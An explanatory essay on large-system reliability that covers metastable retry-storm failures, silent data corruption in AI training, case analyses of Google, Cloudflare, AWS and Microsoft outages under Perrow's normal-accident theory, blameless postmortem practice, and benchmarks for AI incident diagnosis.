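For *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports (more than 600, according to a talk by Huang (2022)) for overloads that had outlasted their triggers. They studied 22 metastable failures from 11 organizations, including one at Twitter, where two of the researchers worked.

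Metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the survey, and engineers used load shedding against over 55% of them. Outages most often lasted four to ten hours, and one at IBM lasted more than three days.

The survey relied on what companies chose to publish, which is mostly about severe outages and often leaves out technical details. The researchers judged for themselves which failures were metastable, and marked several as only plausible. Their count is good evidence that metastable failures recur in serious outages, but it doesn't establish what share of all outages they make up.

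They also reproduced the effect in experiments. In one, a database with three copies handled about 6,200 requests a second, and clients retried up to four times. When the researchers took away 78% of the main server's processing power for ten seconds, the database recovered. When they took away 80% for the same time, its useful work fell by about 90%, and it did not recover during the experiment. It did recover when they shortened the 80% fault to nine seconds or reduced traffic by about 30%. A chaos experiment that used the nine-second fault would have passed and missed the failure that occurred at ten seconds.

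At Twitter, the feedback loop reduced the server's capacity instead of adding requests. During a test at peak load, requests piled up in memory, so the software spent more time clearing unused data. That left less time to answer requests, and more of them piled up. Operators cut the load below its pre-test level, but the service did not recover until they restarted it.

### Predicting the trap

Testing every combination of traffic, time limits and retry rules on a live service would take far too long. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro et al., 2025) describes how AWS narrows the search. Engineers first use a mathematical model to find risky settings within seconds, then check them within minutes using a simulation that follows individual requests. Next, they run an imitation of the service on real AWS computers, which takes hours. Finally, they test the actual service under the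 settings most likely to make it fail.

In one simulation, a server could answer ten requests a second but normally received only five. Clients waited five seconds for an answer and retried up to five times. After a ten-minute surge, the server stayed overloaded if its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered if the queue could hold only 35. The longer queue made the lasting overload possible, although engineers might expect it to protect the service. A request at the back of the longer queue waited 15 seconds, long after its client had given up. In the shorter queue it waited 3.5 seconds, so the answer was still useful.

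The mathematical model works with averages and does not track individual time limits. The imitation service does no real work, and in one comparison its share of retries was 20% higher than the simulation predicted. The team had not yet explained the difference. So far AWS has simulated at most three services that depend on one another. It wants to rule out metastable failures in all its services, but the paper describes its results as first steps and does not report whether outages have become rarer.

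*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of metastable failures in a system's design. It defines a metastable fault as a cycle of components in which each one can disturb the next while trying to recover. In a retry storm, clients waiting for answers send more requests, while the server answers old requests to clear its queue. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a metastable failure cannot occur without such a cycle. Engineers can therefore rule out the failure if they check pairs of components and find no cycle.

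Whether a cycle leads to failure also depends on the order of events. If the server answers new requests before retries, clients get timely answers and stop retrying. Clients can also wait longer after each failed attempt, which gives the server time to catch up.

The paper applies this to an incident at a large gaming company. A program managed a group of servers and replaced any that stopped sending heartbeats. After several servers crashed, the others became so busy that they missed heartbeats too. The program switched them off at once, but their replacements took longer to start, so the servers still running became even busier. The program kept switching servers off and starting new ones even after the crashed ones were working again. This is the reverse of a gray failure, since the health check failed on servers that were still working.

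The solution was to make the manager wait before switching a server off. The wait should be longer than the time a replacement needs to start plus the interval between heartbeat checks. If these are 60 and 10 seconds, the manager should wait more than 70 seconds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that their redesigned manager always recovers once the crashes stop. They assume that commands between the manager and the servers arrive reliably and that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are running. The proof covers a model of the system, and the paper does not report a trial at the gaming company.

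### A normal accident or a design fault

Metastable failures fit much of Perrow's description of a normal accident. Each component does what its designers intended, and the harm comes from a feedback loop between them. The failure also confuses operators, because almost every request fails even though traffic is normal and the server handled it an hour ago. Rolling back the change that started the failure is usually a good response, but here it may have no effect.

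Retry storms are a poor fit in one important way, because engineers now know to expect them and can use simple arithmetic to work out how to prevent them. A company that still has them has an ordinary design fault. If the clients in the earlier example followed Google's rule and limited retries to 10% of their requests, the server would receive at most 88 requests a second. That is within its capacity of 100, so it would recover by itself.

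Other feedback loops are much harder to foresee. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a case in which an air conditioner failed and a processor overheated. One program put the hot server to sleep to cool it. Another detected that the server was idle and sent it more work, which heated it again. Few designers of such programs include temperature in their models, so a check for cycles would probably have missed this one. Unforeseen loops like this are close to what Perrow described.

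Brooker (2021), the AWS engineer, suggests that the right techniques might produce systems without metastable states, but says the known triggers are only a small part of the problem. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* likewise calls protecting systems against unknown metastable failures an open problem.

Cost is another obstacle. Without a limit on retries, the server in the example would need capacity for more than 320 requests a second to stay stable under a load of 80. The database would need ten times its capacity to handle its load without the cache. Charapko (2024), who worked on both the 2021 model and the 2022 survey, argues that running in the vulnerable state is acceptable if engineers understand their workload, make triggers less likely to cause an overload and protect the weakest components. This position is harder to defend for services where an outage of a few hours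 could kill someone.

### Processors that give wrong answers

A faulty processor can produce a wrong result without signaling an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) says that Google, Meta and Alibaba have all observed it. Unlike a gray failure, which affects some users noticeably, a wrong number can go unnoticed by everyone. Computers use error-correcting codes to repair data damaged in memory, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) reports that silent corruption can bypass them. For example, if a processor adds two numbers incorrectly, memory stores the wrong sum as valid data.

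These errors are rare on any one chip, but training a large AI model can use thousands of chips for weeks. If each chip made one silent error in 500 years of use, 16,000 chips, about the number Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model, would together make one every 11 days. Google's Gemini team estimated that such errors could affect its training every one to two weeks, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). Meta attributed 1.4% of unexpected chip-related interruptions in its Llama 3 training to silent corruption, but that figure excludes any errors it never discovered.

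Each training step adjusts a model's weights starting from the previous step's result, so an error can carry forward. *TrainSDC* reports that some errors fade as training continues, while others bias later adjustments and do lasting damage. The errors that look largest at first are not always the most harmful. Some errors cause a sudden rise in the model's prediction errors, which engineers can see, but others only make the finished model worse. A permanently faulty chip may repeatedly add small errors, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) warns that these can compound over billions of adjustments.

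Engineers can watch for unusual training statistics, test chips to find faulty ones, or repeat calculations and compare the results. Repeating every calculation would roughly double the amount of computing. Repeating a random 1% adds much less, but has only a 1% chance of catching any single error. It works better against a chip that keeps making errors, since after 100 errors there is a 63% chance that at least one has been caught.

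If engineers find the corruption and can tell when it started, they can return to a copy of the model saved before then. If the fault went unnoticed for ten days, they would lose ten days of training. If they never find it, the damage becomes part of the finished model. Every server that runs the model then has the same flaw, so comparing the servers' answers would not reveal it.

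## Judging whether a major outage was a system accident

Like a retry storm, a large outage can look like a system accident and turn out to be an ordinary design fault. The difference affects what a company should do next. After a component failure, engineers can add the missing safeguard and expect that kind of outage to stop. If the outage was a system accident, fixing the combination of faults that caused it leaves many other combinations in place, so the company may do better to spend its money on containing failures and recovering from them.

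### Five questions for an incident report

An investigator can turn Perrow's definition into five questions:

1. Did several failures combine? A single one points to a component failure.
2. Was the interaction unforeseen by the people who designed and ran the system?
3. Did the trouble spread faster than operators could understand it? This is a test for tight coupling.
4. Did a safety or efficiency feature contribute? Perrow's theory predicts that this will be common, but his definition does not require it.
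5. Would one ordinary fix have prevented the outage? A yes counts against calling it a system accident.

The last question is the easiest to get wrong, because in hindsight there is nearly always a single fix that would have prevented the accident. Four things failed at Three Mile Island, and preventing any one of them might have prevented the accident, yet it is Perrow's model case of a system accident. An "ordinary" precaution therefore has to be one that the industry already recommended for other reasons. Trying a change on a few servers first qualifies, but a check against one sequence of events that nobody had imagined does not.

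Most of the evidence comes from the companies that had the outages. They know the most about what happened, but they also have reputations to protect, and blaming a rare coincidence makes them look better than blaming a missing test.

### Google and Cloudflare: bad data sent everywhere at once

On June 12, 2025, many Google Cloud services began rejecting requests around the world. Google's incident report traces the problem to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's quota. Two weeks earlier, Google had added a new quota check to the program, releasing the code one region at a time. But no policy used the check yet, so the faulty code never ran during the release. Then a policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control crashed in every region when it read the blank fields.

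Google's engineers started work within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Within about 40 minutes they had switched off the faulty check in every region. Most regions then recovered, but in the large Iowa region all the copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded their shared database. Recovery there took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

This outage was close to a plain component failure. Bad data triggered a bug, and the program crashed, as any engineer would expect. Google said a feature flag would have let it catch the problem in testing. The only interaction between parts occurred when many programs restarted at once, and making each program wait a random time before retrying is a standard precaution.

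Cloudflare's outage of November 18, 2025, is harder to classify. According to Cloudflare's report, engineers were changing database permissions to make access easier to control. A query that built a file for the bot detection system had always returned results from one set of tables. Under the new permissions it returned results from two, so the file listed many items twice. The file grew past a limit of 200 items, which engineers had set to save memory, and the bot detection system crashed when it read the file.

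Cloudflare's engineers wrongly suspected an attack because the network kept failing and recovering. A new file came out every five minutes, and at first only part of the database had the new permissions, so good and bad files alternated. Cloudflare's status page, which ran on another company's computers, happened to go down at the same time, and this strengthened their suspicion. They took about two hours to trace the trouble to the file. Their confusion resembled that at Three Mile Island, but Cloudflare could have prevented the outage by trying each new file on a few servers first.

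### Amazon: a cleanup program deletes the addresses in use

Amazon's outage of October 19 and 20, 2025, fits Perrow's definition better. It began in US-EAST-1, a group of data centers in northern Virginia, with DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services rely on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its network addresses. According to Amazon's account of the outage, one program writes plans listing those addresses, and a second program puts the plans into effect. The second program runs as three copies so that the work continues if one fails.

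Each copy checks that its plan is newer than the one in use before applying it. That night, one copy ran so slowly that its check was out of date by the time it acted. Meanwhile, a second copy had applied a much newer plan and started deleting old ones. The slow copy replaced the new plan with its old one, and the second copy's cleanup then deleted that old plan, along with every address for DynamoDB in the region. The deletion left the records in a state that the programs could not repair, so engineers had to fix them by hand.

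DynamoDB was back in under three hours, but the wider outage lasted most of the next day. Amazon's server rental service keeps a lease on each physical machine, and it needs DynamoDB to renew them. Many leases had run out by the time DynamoDB returned, and the service tried to renew so many at once that the attempts expired before they finished. This was a metastable failure, and Amazon had no established procedure for it. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases.

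A third problem followed when new servers started before their network settings reached them, so their health checks failed, passed and failed again. An automatic safeguard responded by removing working capacity, and engineers had to switch it off.

The original fault was a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two events happens first. Programmers have known for decades how to prevent these, for instance by repeating a check at the moment the program writes its data, which is a good argument for calling the outage an ordinary bug. But fixing the race condition would have left the lease system just as likely to collapse after the next long DynamoDB failure, whatever caused it.

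### Microsoft: a hidden defect at the busiest hour

On November 12, 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organizations, lost access to their mailboxes. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a consultant's summary of Microsoft's final report, gives the length of the disruption as 23 hours and 50 minutes. Many users regained access sooner, but if all of them had lost service for that long, the outage would have used up 33 months of a 99.9% error budget. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026), which uses traffic data from internet providers, reports almost 18 hours from the collapse to the start of recovery.

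Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), dated November 20 and available on a researcher's website, attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online. The defect existed only in Exchange Online's configuration. Three conditions triggered it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved onto the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its daily peak. Microsoft says the servers could have handled all three together without the defect.

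Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive quoted by Infoblox, said a code change in July introduced the defect. The defect involved a lock, which lets only one part of a program use a shared resource at a time while the others wait. Processors with more cores run more parts at once, so more parts compete for the lock. Microsoft had load-tested the software on servers with fewer cores than the ones its customers used, and the defect stayed hidden for over three months.

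Lamanna said nearly 14% of the gateway's server capacity was out of service, and that Teams had moved over about 15 hours earlier. In an invented example of how such conditions can combine, 100 servers share 100 units of work, and the defect locks up any server that handles more than 1.3 units. With 14 servers out, each remaining server handles 1.16 units. If Teams adds 8 units and the daily peak adds 5, each handles 1.31, and servers begin to lock up. If any one of these three conditions were missing, each server would handle 1.26 units or less. Once ten servers have locked up, the remaining 76 must each handle 1.49 units.

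Microsoft's system automatically sent traffic from failed servers to working ones, which then failed too. More than 80% of the servers eventually stopped responding. Infoblox found that Chicago and Santiago lost traffic first, and most of the United States and Canada followed within eight minutes. Of the 32 locations that went offline, half had lost most of their traffic within 14 minutes. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such failures, but Lamanna acknowledged that the barriers between them did not work. Teams and several other services could switch to different gateways, but Exchange Online could not.

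Microsoft first notified customers roughly 20 minutes after the widespread failures began, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). By then the outage had spread across several continents. Tsai's *Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a later status message in which Microsoft admitted that its efforts so far had not brought the expected relief.

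Email programs kept trying to connect, so servers that came back failed again under the waiting traffic. Connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above normal while responses fell to about 73% below normal, which meant roughly six times as many attempts per response as usual. Microsoft's automatic recovery could not handle a failure this broad. Microsoft eventually applied the fix to large batches of servers, sometimes more than half a region at a time. A canary release would have started with a few servers, but those would have faced the whole backlog alone.

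### Four verdicts

| Outage | Several failures? | Unforeseen interaction? | Faster than operators? | Safety or efficiency feature involved? | One ordinary fix? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Mainly one | Only during recovery | Spread in seconds, but understood in ten minutes | Quota check | Yes | Component failure |
| AWS, October 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Spare copies, cleanup, failover | Doubtful | System accident |
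| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Bot detector, memory limit | Yes | Probably a component failure |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Depends on what counts | Yes | Yes | Automatic redistribution | Doubtful | Probably a system accident |

Safety or efficiency features played a part in all four outages, so asking whether they did does not help to distinguish the outages. The answer will almost always be yes, because nearly everything in a large service exists to make it safer or cheaper to run.

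Whether the Microsoft outage was a system accident depends on how one counts failures. Microsoft's final report names a single defect and describes the three conditions as normal. In *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, Deutscher (2026) counts two bugs, one of which appeared only a day before the outage. Maintenance and a busy afternoon are not failures in Perrow's sense, but the partitions and the automatic recovery also failed. Without those failures, the defect might have caused only a short regional outage.

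A load test on the same servers that customers used would have been an ordinary precaution, and it might have exposed the defect if it had also reached that afternoon's load. Microsoft also had some warning that moving traffic between servers could go wrong. The Stack's *microsoft 365 outage redmond does the load balancing shuffle again* describes an earlier ten-hour outage, six weeks after a backlog in Britain, in which Microsoft's engineers struggled to rebalance traffic. A stricter judge could reasonably call November's outage a known kind of cascade that Microsoft had not guarded against well enough.

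### The case for calling them ordinary bugs

Skeptics can go further and argue that talk of normal accidents excuses companies that skipped a basic precaution. Google and Cloudflare each had a bug and a way for new data to reach every server at once, as CrowdStrike did in 2024. The precaution, releasing data in stages, as with code, was already well known. After its November outage, Cloudflare promised to adopt it, but on December 5, 2025, before it had finished, another setting went to its whole network within seconds. About 28% of its web traffic failed for around 25 minutes.

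This is mostly right for Google and Cloudflare. The fast routes had a purpose, since attackers change their methods quickly and a bot detector with an old file lets some of them in. But the bad file crashed programs almost immediately, so testing it on 1% of servers for a few minutes would probably have caught the problem with little loss of protection.

The explanation fits the other two outages less well, because Amazon's race condition did not depend on a new release and Microsoft's defect had been in production longer than any normal canary test lasts.

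A company can also know the remedy without applying it everywhere. In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses (Haranas, 2026, *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Blank fields had also caused Google's outage and the deletion of UniSuper's cloud. If a company has 1,000 routes by which data can reach its servers and protects 99% of them, ten remain unprotected, and engineers may discover them only through outages.

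### Whether famous outages are typical

Four famous cases cannot show how often system accidents happen. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, by Haryadi Gunawi and colleagues (2016), covers a larger sample of 597 outages at 32 internet services, drawn from 1,247 news stories and company reports from 2009 to 2015. Among outages with an identified cause, upgrades accounted for 16%, network failures and bugs for 15% each, and configuration mistakes for 10%.

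The researchers asked why these services' spare equipment had not prevented the outages. They concluded that it helps only if the service notices the failure, switches over without a bug and has a backup that works. Most of those labels sound like component failures, but an outage labeled "network" may therefore involve at least two failures, such as a broken cable and a faulty switchover.

The study can't establish how many of the 597 outages were system accidents. More than half had no published cause, and a one-word cause shows little about how failures interacted. The sample was also limited to outages that reached the news, though many of them are now forgotten.

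Safeguards make combinations of faults look more common than they are, because they stop a larger share of single faults. Suppose a company has 1,000 single faults and ten dangerous combinations of faults a year. Its safeguards stop 99% of the single faults but only half of the combinations, leaving ten outages from single faults and five from combinations. A third of its outages are then system accidents, although combinations make up only 1% of the faults and combinations that occur. The share is probably even higher among famous outages, because those that get past every safeguard receive the most attention and the longest reports.

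### The outages of November 12 to 17, 2026

Microsoft's outage was the first of nine in six days on a list that Hochstein compiled from news reports. What was known about their triggers when the list appeared on November 18 varies a great deal:

| Date | Organization | Reported trigger |
|---|---|---|
| November 12 | Microsoft | Defect from July, under heavy load |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New router |
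| November 13 | Workday | Recovery site connected to live databases |
| November 13 | Anthropic | Not disclosed |
| November 16 | United Airlines | Not disclosed |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Software bug |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language |
| November 17 | Apple | Internal update |
| November 17 | Marriott | Not disclosed |

The FAA's failure had the most visible effects. A router problem in El Dorado, Arkansas, disrupted radar data and communications with aircraft, and the agency ordered a nationwide ground stop. Deutscher reports more than 12,000 canceled flights. Hochstein adds that the network was saturated, with 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. The leading explanation was the installation of a new router, and the contractor L3Harris later blamed an incompatibility between two types of router.

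If that account holds, each router may have worked as designed, and the outage would be a good candidate for a system accident. Dividing air traffic control into separate sectors normally keeps it loosely coupled, but the sectors shared a communications network. The FAA could still keep aircraft on the ground, which is expensive but safe.

Officials attributed the whole run of outages to organizations hurrying to fix thousands of security flaws that AI models had found in recent months. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said authorities had ruled out cyberattacks and believed the disruptions came from patching on a much larger scale than before. Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress much the same. Hochstein responds that only the NSA's outage was explicitly reported to involve patching.

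Security patching could plausibly contribute to an outage. Cloudflare's outage of December 2025 happened while its engineers were rushing to protect customers from a newly announced flaw in React, a widely used programming tool. Patching can also contribute indirectly, because taking servers offline for updates reduces spare capacity. Microsoft had servers out for planned maintenance, though it did not attribute the outage to security patches. Apple's internal update may or may not have been a patch.

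Clayton may have seen evidence that companies had not published. But from what is public, patching does not explain the FAA's router or Workday's test, and three of the nine organizations had disclosed no cause. One confirmed case in nine is too little to support a claim about the whole week.

Part of the run may also be coincidence. The 32 services in the 2016 study together averaged 1.6 reported outages a week, and the world has far more than 32 important services. If newsworthy outages average three a week and happen independently, the chance of nine or more in a given week is about 1 in 260, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 18%. Reporters were probably also quicker to cover small outages after Microsoft's. According to Deutscher, United lost some applications for 30 minutes, which affected fewer than 150 flights.

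A better test would compare organizations that sped up their patching with those that did not, and count outages of all sizes in both groups. Companies would have to disclose what they changed before each outage, which several of the nine have not.

### Dependence on a few providers

The Microsoft outage affected police departments, schools, governments and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Haranas. A month earlier, an underground cable fault had cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centers in London. A mistake in the power controls delayed recovery, and banks, courts and hospitals had trouble for about six hours. TechRadar's *Microsoft reveals the cause of its catastrophic Outlook outage* links the Microsoft failure to the chlorine gas poisoning of 15 hotel guests in Germany. If the link is sound, people had come to rely on an office service for work in which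 a failure could injure people.

Customers may not know which providers they depend on. When Google Cloud failed in June 2025, a Cloudflare storage service failed too, because part of it ran on another company's cloud. Programs that used the service then broke, including those of customers who had never chosen Google.

Large providers may well be more reliable than the systems their customers would run themselves. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run their own email, and each system is down for nine hours a year at random times. On average, about one hospital is without email at any moment, and its neighbors can help. If all of them move to a provider that is down for three hours a year, the total time lost falls by two-thirds, which would count as an improvement under an error budget. But all 1,000 now lose email in the same three hours, when no neighbor can help.

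In *The Next Catastrophe* (2007), Perrow argued that societies should break up dangerous concentrations of people, hazardous materials and economic power, including on the internet. Customers can do little of this on their own. After Amazon's October 2025 outage took down the messaging service Signal, its president, Meredith Whittaker, told critics that only three or four companies have the worldwide infrastructure such a service needs.

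A company can spread its work over several clouds, but this costs more and gives its engineers more to maintain. Anthropic does this, and CNBC reported that its Claude models kept working through Amazon's outage. But Claude's website relied on Cloudflare to pass traffic to it, and when Cloudflare failed the following month, users could not reach the site. The failure also blocked ChatGPT, so a customer who kept an OpenAI account as a backup for Claude could have lost both at once.

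## Learning from incidents through blameless postmortems

Many internet companies publish reports after an outage and also write a fuller account for internal use, called a blameless postmortem. Its purpose is to identify the conditions that contributed to the incident without punishing individuals.

### From an incident to a list of repairs

Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to decide in advance which incidents will need a postmortem. Common triggers are any loss of data, an outage or a recovery time beyond a set threshold, and an engineer having to step in, such as to roll back a release. A failure of the monitoring system also counts, since it usually means a person found the problem. Anyone with a stake in the service can also ask for a postmortem.

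*Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in Google's second book on SRE, works through a real incident involving servers that Google keeps in other companies' buildings. A program retiring one rack of these servers erased its disks but failed before finishing the job, so engineers ran it again. The second run looked up the rack's active machines and got an empty list, because the first run had already removed them. A bug made the next step treat the empty list as "no filter", and within minutes the program had erased the disks of all of these servers worldwide.

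The writer of a postmortem first builds a timeline from logs, chat messages and interviews, then lists the contributing conditions, which here were the second run, the bug and a weak limit on how many machines the program could retire at once. A good postmortem also records what limited the damage. Google's main data centers had enough spare capacity to take over the traffic, so few users noticed anything during the two days it took to reinstall the machines. Without that record, a manager might later cut the spare capacity to save money.

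Each repair, or action item, needs an owner, a priority and a clear end point. *Postmortem Action Items* (Lunney, Lueder and Beyer, 2017) recommends replacing "investigate monitoring" with adding an alert for when a service's error rate exceeds 1%. After the disk erasure, Google's action items included an alert for when too many machines disappear and a rule against any single operation affecting several classes of server. Google requires at least one high-priority action item after every incident that users notice.

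Senior engineers check the draft postmortem for gaps, and the team then shares it as widely as it can. Google shared this one less than a week after the incident ended. New engineers sometimes train by reenacting the incident from an old postmortem, with the person who led the original response present.

### Why the writers avoid blame

A blaming account of the disk erasure might read, "An engineer carelessly reran the script and wiped our machines." A blameless one might read, "The engineer reran the script because the first run had stopped partway, and the script took an empty list to mean every machine." The first version leads to a reprimand or more training. A colleague who reads the second can ask which other programs treat an empty list that way, why the failed run gave no warning that a retry was dangerous, and why nothing stopped the script after the first hundred machines.

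The safety researcher Sidney Dekker calls the older approach the Bad Apple Theory, the belief that an organization becomes safe by removing its careless people. In *Just Culture* (2007), he looked for a way to hold people accountable without frightening them into silence. John Allspaw brought the idea to web companies in 2012 with an essay about Etsy, reposted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*.

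Allspaw argues that engineers who expect to be punished leave out details, so managers know less about how people really work, faults stay hidden, and the next error becomes more likely. Etsy instead asked engineers what they had done, seen, expected and assumed, and promised not to punish them for the answers. It still expected them to help prevent a repeat. Allspaw assumes that an action made sense to the person who took it, or they would not have taken it. Cook adds that anyone who knows how an accident ended will find the warning signs more obvious than they were at the time.

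Google's first book on SRE cites Allspaw and traces blamelessness further back, to healthcare and aviation. It says "with confidence" that Google has fewer outages because of postmortems, but gives no figures.

### Whether a complex failure has a root cause

Many companies ask their engineers for the root cause of an incident. Cook thinks this is a mistake, because each contributor to a complex failure is harmless without the others. Removing either the second run or the bug would have saved Google's disks, and a strict limit would have saved most of them. Calling any one of these the root cause is a choice, which Cook attributes to a social need to blame something specific. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, Allspaw makes the same point by observing that nobody asks for the root cause of a successful product launch.

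Managers have a limited number of engineers and must give them something to fix. Google's writers keep the term "root cause", often in the plural. Lunney and colleagues recommend the "five whys", in which engineers keep asking why until they reach something they can change. They warn against stopping when the answer is a person.

Much of this dispute depends on whether the same failure will happen again. Cook says an identical accident is extremely unlikely because the mixture of hidden faults keeps changing. But records of everyday incidents show many repeats. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (2023) studied a year of incidents at a Microsoft email service. Among those that recurred, 93.8% did so within 20 days, and one kind came back 11 times in 15 days. *Mining Root Cause Knowledge from Cloud Service Incident Investigations for AIOps* (2022)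 examined more than 2,000 investigations of serious incidents. Repeats continued throughout the period, were about as severe as new incidents, and took about as long to resolve. That study measured repetition by how many words two reports shared, which is a rough test.

Both sides can be right about different incidents. Many routine incidents have one main fault that recurs until someone repairs it, and a manager is right to demand that repair. Cook was writing about catastrophes, where containing the damage matters more, as it does in system accidents. Three years after the disk erasure, Google had another incident that took many servers of the same kind out of use. The earlier repairs had not prevented it, but they made it much smaller and slower.

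### How engineers understand systems they cannot see

In March 2017 about 20 people from Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University met in New York to compare incidents. *Winter storm STELLA*, the SNAFUcatchers report on the meeting, starts from the fact that engineers never see running software directly. They see text and graphs and infer the rest from a mental model, which is always incomplete and goes out of date as other people change the system. The safety researcher David Woods argues that any one person's model of a system becomes less accurate as the system grows more complex.

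One team couldn't set up a single test server because its version of Apache, a program that serves web pages, was incompatible with a new application. The engineers changed the installation instructions to use the newest version. An automatic updater followed the same instructions and began installing that version on several hundred live servers, where it would not start. The site kept running because the updater was broken on a few machines, which still had the old version.

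Another company recorded every command its engineers typed, partly to help reconstruct incidents in postmortems. When a program that processed logs stalled, the recorder could not save its entries. Each new command then hung until the recorder timed out, which slowed the engineers' response to the incident.

SNAFUcatchers found no root cause in any of its three cases. Each involved an interaction that had surprised experts, and the faults behind it had been present for weeks or months. On this view, correcting engineers' mental models of the system is at least as valuable as listing repairs. The companies chose their own cases, though, and all three were incidents engineers had contained before they became full outages. The cases therefore illustrate how experts get surprised but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

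### Whether organizations learn

Drawing on thousands of postmortems at Google, Lunney and colleagues report that the most common shortcoming is a lack of follow-up. High-priority actions get done sooner on average, but among actions still open, those of the second-highest priority are almost as old as those of the lowest. A high priority therefore seems to make little difference to an action that is not completed early. They do not report what share of actions remain unfinished.

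Its example of a well-run plan has 20 actions scheduled over 21 days, and the team finishes on day 25. If that team's incidents recurred as quickly as those at the Microsoft email service, most repeats would happen before the team finished the last repair. A team therefore needs a quick partial fix as well as a thorough one.

Companies may circulate postmortems that nobody uses. SNAFUcatchers found that some companies keep large libraries of postmortems that few employees consult. One participant called such a library "a write-only memory." Learning between companies is even harder. Google published its disk-erasure case in 2018, but in 2026 Cloudflare's cleanup program misread an empty value in much the same way.

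### Why average repair time misleads

Many managers judge their progress by the mean time to resolve an incident, or MTTR. Suppose a team has ten incidents in a quarter, nine lasting 30 minutes and one lasting ten hours. The mean is 87 minutes, though no incident lasted close to that long. If the next quarter happens to have only 30-minute incidents, MTTR falls by 66%, even if the team has changed nothing.

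Real incidents follow a similar pattern. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) had collected more than 1,800 public incident reports from almost 600 organizations by the time of its 2021 report. Companies had resolved 53% of the incidents within two hours, but a few lasted much longer. By 2022 the database had grown to nearly 10,000 incidents, and the VOID reports no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity.

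At Google, Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, used simulations to test whether MTTR can reveal a real improvement, and concluded that it is poorly suited to the purpose. The data came from three companies with 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents, according to Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, ran a similar simulation with a different kind of average, the geometric mean, which very long incidents distort less:

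| Incidents before and after the change | Real reduction in duration | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 each | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 each | 10% | 47% |
| 4,000 each | 10% | 96% |
| 100 each | 50% | 97% |

In a simulation, a company with 100 incidents a year needed 80 years of data to reliably detect a 10% improvement in average incident duration (MTTR). The VOID recommends that companies stop using such averages. Benninghoff agrees about MTTR but would keep collecting durations, because 80 companies of that size could supply the same amount of data in one year, and even one company can detect a very large improvement. The simulation assumes that durations are lognormally distributed, which the VOID found at some organizations but not at others.

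To check whether its postmortems work, a company could instead count repeated incidents and overdue actions, which relate more directly to the purpose of postmortems.

### AI systems that diagnose incidents

Language models could shorten the search for an incident's cause. OpenRCA, a benchmark published in 2025, gave models the monitoring data from 335 failures in three business systems. The best model in the original test, Claude 3.5, solved 11% of the cases. Models have improved greatly since then, so the figure is useful mainly as a baseline.

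*CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 950 public incident reports from five services, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. It removes sentences that give away the cause, then asks a model to name the cause and propose a remedy. This is easier in one respect than diagnosing a live outage, because the engineers who wrote the reports had already picked out the relevant facts. The benchmark grades answers against the company's own explanation, so a model scores well by agreeing with the company, even if the company overlooked something.

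Some systems show the model similar past incidents, which helps only if there are any. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) found a close match for 18.8% of incidents, while 10.7% resembled nothing in the company's history. Engineers probably need the most help with the second group, which is likely to include any new system accident.

People often have to intervene in software incidents even when automation is involved. *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software* (Nash, 2024) searched more than 10,000 VOID reports and analyzed 189 incidents involving automation. People had to help resolve 75% of them. The share is probably lower among all faults involving automation, because companies have little reason to report faults that their software repaired unnoticed.

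Faster diagnosis may also leave engineers less prepared for incidents that a model can't diagnose. If the model finds the fault and rolls back the change within a minute, users benefit, but the engineers skip the search that would have corrected their understanding of the system. Reviewing some of the model's diagnoses in postmortems would teach them part of what they missed.

### What companies leave out

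Blamelessness can protect managers as well as engineers. SNAFUcatchers found that postmortems concentrate on code and rarely examine staffing, deadlines or management decisions. After an expensive failure, the meeting may become a "stage play" of vetted statements. Punishment becomes more likely as losses grow, so engineers have the most reason to keep quiet about the most serious incidents. SNAFUcatchers adds that many "blameless" reviews are only sanctionless, meaning that they still attribute the failure to someone but impose no penalty. A postmortem can examine a manager's decision as it would an engineer's, by asking why cutting the test budget seemed reasonable at the time, but only if someone is willing to ask that in front of the manager.

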